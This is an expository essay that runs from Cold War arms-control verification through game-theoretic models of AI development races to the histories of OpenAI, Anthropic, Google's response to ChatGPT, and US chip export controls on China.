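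The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 built on those procedures. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and let inspectors check the number of warheads on missiles they selected. By then the Soviet economy was failing and Mikhail Gorbachev no longer treated the West as a certain enemy, so a hidden advantage was worth less to Moscow. Stalin probably would not have accepted the same inspection rules.

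The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that detecting a violation is not enough. It says Washington has often been reluctant to confront violators, and has kept to agreements long after opponents stopped doing so, in order to protect the negotiating process. A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia gives this argument some support. American satellites found it in 1983, at a location the ABM Treaty did not allow. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. Washington could safely wait because a single unfinished radar could not defend the Soviet Union.

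## 2013 to 2023: the first formal models of an AI race

Cold War treaties dealt mostly with stockpiles, and a side that fell behind in missiles could usually build more. In a race to invent something, the loser may get no second chance, because the first to finish can take most of the value. Economists were already studying such races between firms competing for a patent in the 1970s. From 2013, a few researchers built similar models for AI and added the danger that the winner may release something that harms everybody.

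### When a small lead makes the rival quit

The early patent-race models differed on how much a lead helps. In some, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of a discovery, so nobody could pull ahead and everyone competed to the end. In others, research was so predictable that whoever started first was sure to finish first, so rivals did not start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that a head start of any size can drive out a rival even when discovery depends partly on luck.

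In their basic model, two equally good firms compete for a patent that goes only to the first to make the discovery. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. Each pays the same cost per month, and neither can work faster. The chance of a discovery rises with the time a firm has already spent, so the firm that started first always has the better chance. Each firm can see whether the other is still working, and a firm that stops cannot return. Neither can commit in advance to continuing whatever happens.

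Under these conditions the follower quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's. Research loses money at first and pays only after a firm has gained enough experience. If both firms keep working, the leader is the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. The follower would then have to leave, because it has not reached that point. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to begin. This result requires that firms cannot make binding promises, because a follower that could commit itself to continue regardless could make the leader quit instead.

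The result changes if the follower can overtake the leader. If research has two stages, a follower that is lucky in the first takes the lead, and the former leader may then drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the hope of overtaking can keep a follower in the race, at least for a time, even though the two firms cannot both profit by continuing indefinitely.

Secrecy has a similar effect. In another version of the model, discovery takes a fixed number of steps, and in each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost. Neither firm learns what the other did until the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to one step per period. A follower one step behind may try to catch up before the leader notices. Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 0.8 and two cost 2, and the leader has one step to go while the follower has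 two. If the leader takes one step and the follower takes two, they tie and each has an even chance of the patent. In equilibrium, the follower gives up 76 percent of the time. The leader still takes two steps 60 percent of the time, although it needs only one, to avoid a tie in case the follower is trying to catch up.

For anyone who favours an early lead in AI, this is the best result that theory offers, since the rival gives up and the leader can then slow down. But it assumes that losing does no harm beyond missing the prize. A firm that quits a patent race gets zero, whereas a state that expects its rival to overpower it would suffer a heavy loss by quitting. Avoiding that loss makes winning more valuable, and if that value is large enough, both sides do better to race to the end than to quit, even when one is ahead. The assumption that the follower cannot overtake the leader is also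 doubtful for AI, where research has many stages, laboratories hide some of their work and ideas leak.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the first well-known model of a race in which the prize itself is dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

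A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected gain of about *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, its expected gain is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if *Δ* ≥ *e*.

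For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. If the leader were completely safe and the follower stayed behind, these would rise to 1 and 0.5. But a follower facing a completely safe leader could win with a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of just under 0.8 instead of the 0.5 from staying behind. The whole 60 percent risk arises because the follower cannot credibly promise to stay behind, a commitment problem like the one that Fearon and Powell described for war.

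More teams make this worse, because the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), and a smaller gap means less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. The same cut lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that it wins. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by cutting safety. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.

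The table gives the risk of disaster, in percent, that follows from these formulas for two sets of values.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Its own capability | 33 | 67 | 56 | 72 |
| Every team's capability | 42 | 67 | 42 | 67 |

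Armstrong and colleagues called it surprising that information raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. When they know everyone's capability, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close. If capability varies widely, two teams are more often close together than both weak. The same reasoning explains an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. With private knowledge, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because five teams are seldom all weak.

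But the warning about information is less general than the report's summary suggests. In the last two columns of the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always the safest of the three, though a real laboratory can hardly choose not to know its own capability.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of information, which is that it lets rivals verify agreements. Its teams cannot make agreements, so learning about a rival can only change how recklessly they race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. They recommend reducing enmity, merging teams and favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

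### When a small edge does not guarantee victory

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If one state's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 62 percent if *m* is 5 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

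More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then increases a state's chance of victory by more. When *m* is close to zero, cutting safety barely increases that chance, and both states choose full safety.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. This knowledge discourages a state that learns it is far behind, but it makes two states that learn they are level compete harder. In the main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Near a tie, a less certain outcome quickly lowers the reward for cutting corners, so states that know they are tied become much safer. States that do not know how close their rival is change their behaviour less. Even in a completely decisive race, the harm from public knowledge can be slight. With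 the same values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private.

An earlier draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), discusses what *m* might mean for AI. If progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, the side with more resources will probably win and the race is decisive. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, luck matters more. The published article concludes that openness is safer early in a technology's development and secrecy is safer near the end. That advice would be awkward to follow, because rivals most need verification when one of them may be about to win, and the conclusion depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI.

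Emery-Xu and colleagues changed a second assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. Losing states also test dangerous systems, so they let the overall risk depend partly on the loser's safety. A state then benefits less from its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to the risk, they choose only 55 percent as much safety as they would if only the winner's safety mattered. This ratio holds as long as neither safety level reaches the maximum. The loser also tends to be the weaker and more reckless side. Letting the loser contribute to the risk seems the better assumption for AI, because several developers can run dangerous systems at the same time.

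The article illustrates its results with the missile gap, the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, but these cases do not test the model. The missile gap, for instance, led the United States to build more missiles, whereas the model is about how much safety a state gives up to finish first.

### When recklessness spreads

A model of two calculating governments may not fit an industry in which many companies copy one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate whoever earns more. Pairs of developers race through *W* rounds towards a large final prize *B*, and in each round they also share a smaller benefit *b* from the products they sell.

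A developer that plays SAFE has *c* deducted from its payoff each round and works at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE avoids the deduction and works at a higher speed *v*, but each round there is a probability *f* that others discover its unsafe play and it loses that round's benefit. The table shows what a developer earns per round, excluding the final prize and any disaster. The example uses *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.1.

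| Developer's choice and rival's choice | Payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* | 1.00 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | (1 − *f*)*b*/(*v* + 1) + *fb* − *c* | 0.84 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | (1 − *f*)*vb*/(*v* + 1) | 2.16 |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 | 1.98 |

Some developers always play SAFE and some always play UNSAFE. Others start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. With probability *r*, a developer that always plays UNSAFE suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

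When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. If half the prize, spread over *W* rounds, counts as 1, two safe developers get 1 each. Two unsafe ones get *v*(1 − *r*) each, since they finish sooner but may lose everything. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2*v*(1 − *r*) because it takes the whole prize, and the safe one gets nothing. Developers as a group do better all safe than all unsafe when 1 > *v*(1 − *r*), that is, when *r* > 1 − 1/*v*. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation when its payoffs against both kinds of rival add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour, which requires 1 > 3*v*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

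With *v* = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of disaster is above 0.78, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, recklessness spreads even though all developers would gain from safety, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues say regulation would do harm, because developers earn more on average if everyone is reckless.

These ranges correspond to familiar games. At *r* = 0.6, an unsafe developer gets a payoff of 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 0.7, these payoffs fall to 0.9 and 0.45, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, because a developer now prefers to be safe if its rival is. To choose safety, though, it must be at least 82 percent sure that its rival will be safe. The required confidence falls to 50 percent at the 0.78 boundary, where safety starts to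 spread.

Copying a rival's behaviour does not help in a short race. One reckless round puts the rival far enough ahead to win the prize, even though the copier then speeds up too. More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps. With five developers, its upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one reckless developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The finding that regulation can do harm depends on the model averaging payoffs over time, so that finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. If speed only decided who won, two reckless developers would share the same prize as two safe ones but would also risk losing it. Safety would then be better for the group at any level of risk, and the region where regulation does harm would disappear. Some benefits of AI, such as new medicines, are worth more if they come sooner, but nothing suggests that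 the gain is exactly proportional to speed.

"Social welfare" in the paper also means the average payoff of the developers, not the public. If each disaster harmed outsiders as much as success would have benefited the developer, then with *v* = 1.5 it would be worthwhile for all developers to be reckless only at a risk below one in six, instead of one in three. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also ruins the safe rival, but this changes neither boundary in a short race, because the safe rival has already lost the prize.

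In a long race, the benefits earned along the way matter more than the prize, and recklessness spreads less easily. With the values in the table, developers that start safe and then copy their rival displace reckless ones when the risk is above about 0.25. But up to a risk of about 0.49, developers would earn more if all of them were reckless. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between these two levels, which again leaves out the public, who would bear some of the risk. The model is more useful for showing that retaliation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, deters recklessness only if the race lasts long enough.

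### Waiting until a technology is safer

A developer can also delay deploying a system until it understands the system better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) drew on the patent-race literature to study this choice. In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has the same chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology always works and is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing to the rival lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

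Two rivals can sometimes hold off deploying without any agreement. Suppose both have reached level 2 and neither has deployed anything. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected loss is *e*/2, where *e* is their enmity. If one deploys the weaker version now, it causes a disaster with probability *δ*, and with probability *σ* the attempt fails harmlessly and the race continues. Its expected loss is then *δ* + *σe*/2. Waiting is at least as good as deploying when *δ* ≥ (1 − *σ*)*e*/2. With enmity of 0.3 and a version that fails harmlessly half the time, the risk of disaster has to be at least 7.5 percent, or 15 percent at twice the enmity.

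This comparison explains why making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' charts of the effect, the weaker version has a 5 percent risk of disaster and otherwise fails half the time, while the most capable version fails harmlessly only one time in twenty. The chance of moving up a level is 25 percent per period. If two states are tied at level 2 with enmity of 0.3, and the most capable version has a 22 percent risk of disaster, both deploy the weaker version and the race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time. If researchers then cut the most capable version's risk to 18 percent, both states switch to it and the overall risk rises to about 19 percent. The most capable version's risk would have to fall to about 8 percent to make the race as safe as before.

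The jump is this large partly because the model offers only a few versions of the technology. If states could choose from a continuous range, they would give up safety more gradually. The effect also disappears when enmity is high enough, because both states then deploy the most capable version anyway, so any improvement to it makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues therefore do not argue against safety research, but suggest that in some cases researchers should wait to share a partial advance, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it.

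In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities are most dangerous when they are tied. The other main result from Stafford and colleagues is that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. A follower at level 1 can compete only by deploying technology at the limit of what it understands, whereas at level 2 it can deploy something equally capable at much lower risk. When enmity is lower or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

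The models differ because they make different assumptions about what catching up means. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability only helps a team win, and a team that is far behind cannot win without giving up more safety than victory is worth. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, catching up also brings the knowledge needed to avoid a disaster, and a follower can win by deploying first. Which model better fits AI depends on whether making systems more capable also teaches developers how to control them.

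The two rivals also hold back because the technology will become safe at level 3, which both will reach at no cost and at the same average pace. Stafford and colleagues found largely similar results when even the highest level remained risky, but they note that a safe final level strengthens the incentive to wait. Where several outcomes are possible, they report the least risky one, so their figures apply to rivals who manage to coordinate on caution.

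### A lead that the rival can answer

In the three models of an AI race that compare leaders with followers, neither side can spend more to get ahead. Chance sets capability in two of them, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues both sides learn at the same average rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military budget. But a state can move money within its budget, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project.

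The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* show what could happen if teams could buy capability. In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader raises its capability to 1.1, the gap grows to 0.5 and the leader can be completely safe. Both teams benefit, with the leader's expected payoff rising from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. If the follower matched the increase, the gap would return to 0.2 and the risk of disaster to 60 percent. To gain from responding, the follower would have to overtake the leader by more than 0.25, even if the extra capability cost it nothing.

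With enmity of 0.9, the same investment is much less likely to settle the race. The leader's safety rises only to 0.56, and the follower's expected payoff is about 0.056 if it accepts defeat. Overtaking the leader by 0.06 would raise that payoff to 0.067, even though the risk of disaster would then be 93 percent. The former leader would have the same reason to retake the lead.

A leader might instead persuade the follower to stay behind by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower holds back, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

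## 2014 to early 2025: how companies and governments entered the AI race

The formal models begin with competitors who are already racing, but real companies and governments first had to decide to enter. Some of their reasons are recorded in emails, court filings and official plans. To show that one side's move started another's, we need evidence that the rival changed course, and documents or timing that connect the change to the first move. The order of events alone is not enough, and several famous episodes of the AI race do not meet this standard.

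### From DeepMind to OpenAI

In January 2014 Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind, a London company whose three founders had set out in 2010 to build AGI. Companies were already competing for AI researchers. Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind, and in December 2012 Google had outbid Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind for a company consisting of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two students.

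The purchase did create one new competitor, OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk likewise said the original plan was for a laboratory that would try to catch up with Google.

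The founders announced OpenAI that December. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). They announced $1 billion. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, together about a seventh of the announced sum. By Schelling's standard, the announcement was a weak commitment because the founders gave up little by making it.

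The emails leave little doubt that Google's lead caused the founding of OpenAI, but there is much less evidence that OpenAI then made Google hurry. Google's DeepMind had built a Go program that beat the European champion two months before OpenAI existed. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google would probably have kept the design to itself if it had thought OpenAI was close behind.

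By September 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared each other. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but that the company structure under discussion could give Musk the same power. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

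The money came from Microsoft, which was also worried about Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed the company's leaders that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training large models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI 40 days later. The email, which became public in an antitrust case, is good evidence of a motive because Scott wrote it privately and before the deal.

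### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

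The follower in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot credibly make this kind of promise. In that model, a follower gives way to a completely safe leader only if the leader's advantage in capability is at least as large as the follower's enmity. "Value-aligned" roughly means low enmity, so OpenAI promised to give way when it would have had the least to gain by continuing.

The charter also let OpenAI decide whether a rival met the conditions, and its next passage said that the company had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. He did not say that the odds were better than even, and OpenAI did not stop competing. If each company believed that it was the careful one, neither would ever owe the other any help.

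OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in October 2025, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But the company's new principles of 2026 omit the charter's promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. They also put more weight on the economic benefits of AI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

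### Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT

Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in December 2020. They founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that gave safety more weight as models grew. They also believed that useful safety research required the most advanced models, so they entered the race despite their concern that it was unsafe. Musk also added a competitor in 2023 when he founded xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to four reduces the average gap between the top two by 40 percent. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety falls in proportion to that gap.

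By its own account, Anthropic at first held back its Claude model, training the first version in the spring of 2022 and using it for safety research instead of releasing it. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard Anthropic had a chatbot and hurried to release their own first. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's staff received the order in mid-November 2022 and released ChatGPT thirteen days later. If these reports are right, OpenAI rushed to beat a launch that Anthropic had decided to postpone. The rival product existed, unlike the Soviet missiles of 1960, but OpenAI could not respond to Anthropic's restraint because Anthropic had not announced it.

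Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one company's release changing another's behaviour. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not opened it to the public, partly because wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. A chatbot that answered questions directly also threatened Google's income from search advertising. In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams to new AI products.

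| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft adds an OpenAI chatbot to its search engine, Bing | 69 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude | 104 |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu presents Ernie Bot in Beijing | 106 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to its first users | 111 |
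| 20 April 2023 | Google merges its Brain laboratory with DeepMind | 141 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google releases Gemini | 371 |

Google had gone 18 months without releasing LaMDA, but it announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. It also seems to have accepted more risk. *The New York Times* described an internal presentation from January 2023 that proposed faster reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Anthropic said it released Claude once the gap between the model and publicly available systems had narrowed, so OpenAI's releases were part of the reason.

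OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so GPT-4 does not belong in the same chain. Google released its next four major models at intervals of 50, 210, 71 and 300 days after opening Bard, so its releases did not keep coming faster. ChatGPT changed what Google was willing to release and how it organised its research, but these dates don't show that ChatGPT permanently shortened the time between models.

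### Why nobody paused in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

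No leading laboratory agreed. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was still building on GPT-4. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini. xAI, which Musk had registered thirteen days before the letter appeared, released its first model in November.

One difficulty with the proposed six-month pause was that it set the ceiling at GPT-4, a model OpenAI already had. Its rivals could have used the time to catch up without breaking the pause, so OpenAI had the most reason to object. A halt to MIRV testing in 1970 would instead have favoured the United States, which was ahead, because the Soviet Union could not have caught up without tests.

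The signatories also had no way to check that anyone had stopped. A training run happens inside private data centres and can take only a few months, so a company that cheated might have finished before anyone noticed. A company could not assume that all its rivals would cooperate, either. Suppose that five laboratories are in a trust dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and that if one races, the others no longer benefit from holding back. Each laboratory should hold back only if the chance that all four others will do so is above one third. If their decisions are independent and equally likely, each of the four must be at least 76 percent likely to hold back. If the payoff for being left behind is −5 instead of 0, the required likelihood rises to 93 percent.

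Some people opposed a pause even if American firms kept to it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said it would simply benefit China. Chinese companies were behind at the time, and their own government was slowing them down. Baidu did not get permission to open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August 2023, more than five months after presenting it.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

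In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to keep up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

China was already working on AI before AlphaGo's match against Lee. Baidu had bid for Hinton's company in 2012 and opened a research laboratory in Silicon Valley. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI programme, which officials could hardly have written from scratch in the two months after the match. Chinese planners also studied the AI strategy papers that the Obama administration published in October 2016. Many writers call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", and two professors who had advised the government made much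 the same comparison to *The New York Times*. AlphaGo probably made the subject more urgent and raised it to a higher level of government, but the evidence does not show that China would have had no plan without it.

DeepMind, a British laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go, not to gain power for a government. If AlphaGo did speed up Chinese policy, a commercial project had the effect that an early commitment by a state would have had.

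China's plan then alarmed the American government. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission reported in 2021 that America was not prepared to compete. American officials repeatedly cited the plan's 2030 goal, so the link between the plan and American concern is clearer than the link between AlphaGo and the plan. They sometimes read the plan as a programme for AGI, though it mostly concerned applying AI in industry, public services and defence.

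### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, officially because they could help China build weapons. Three weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in chips and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how a general worry about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a policy of slowing China in particular.

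China had wanted its own chip industry for years. Its main state investment fund for semiconductors raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. Had the third round grown by the same 47 percent as the second, it would have reached 300 billion yuan, so by this crude measure the 2022 US export controls account for only about 44 billion. Even the 2019 round may have been partly a reaction to the United States cutting Huawei off from much American technology that May.

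China's chip breakthrough of August 2023 also began before the controls. That month, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, while the American commerce secretary was visiting. But analysts had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022.

Other Chinese responses are easier to attribute to the controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions that complied with the rules, and Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered $5 billion of them before the United States extended the rules to cover them in October 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of foreign components in 2024 and 2025. A teardown showed that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. In December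 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. Huawei's remaining stock, together with memory smuggled in 2025, may still be enough for about 430,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

### Did the controls slow China or hasten its self-reliance?

The case that the controls held China back rests on China's small share of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth after adding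 smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent through the cloud.

China's domestic chip production is further behind. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and the ban on advanced chipmaking machines limits their quality. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. David Feith notes in a Hudson Institute paper that Chinese executives also complain of shortages.

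The evidence for the opposite view is the change in who supplies China. Nvidia says it had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. For 2025, the research firm IDC estimated Nvidia's share at 55 percent and Chinese makers' at 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's and Huawei's shares at about 40 percent each, and forecast 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). CXMT, China's main memory maker, reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times the figure a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper *Global Times*, credits the growth to tighter American controls as well as demand. But CXMT said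 higher memory prices had also contributed, so its output grew less than its revenue.

Both sets of figures can be right, since Huawei can take most of the Chinese market even as that market's share of the world's shrinks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts alternately praise and condemn the controls because they have no agreed measure of success. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei's domestic supply will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, while its advantage in computing per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine.

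The controls probably affected Chinese demand for domestic chips more than they affected Chinese subsidies. The government had been funding chipmakers since 2014, but AI companies kept buying Nvidia's chips because they were better. Once that supply became unreliable, the companies had a reason to put up with Huawei's chips and write software for them. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, makes a similar argument.

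This effect seems hard to reverse, judging by Beijing's response when Washington relaxed the rules. In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of the H200, a chip well ahead of most that China could make, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so these chips were equal to roughly two thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would be unlikely to leave them there, so Chinese leaders seem to have preferred independence from American suppliers to faster progress in the short run.

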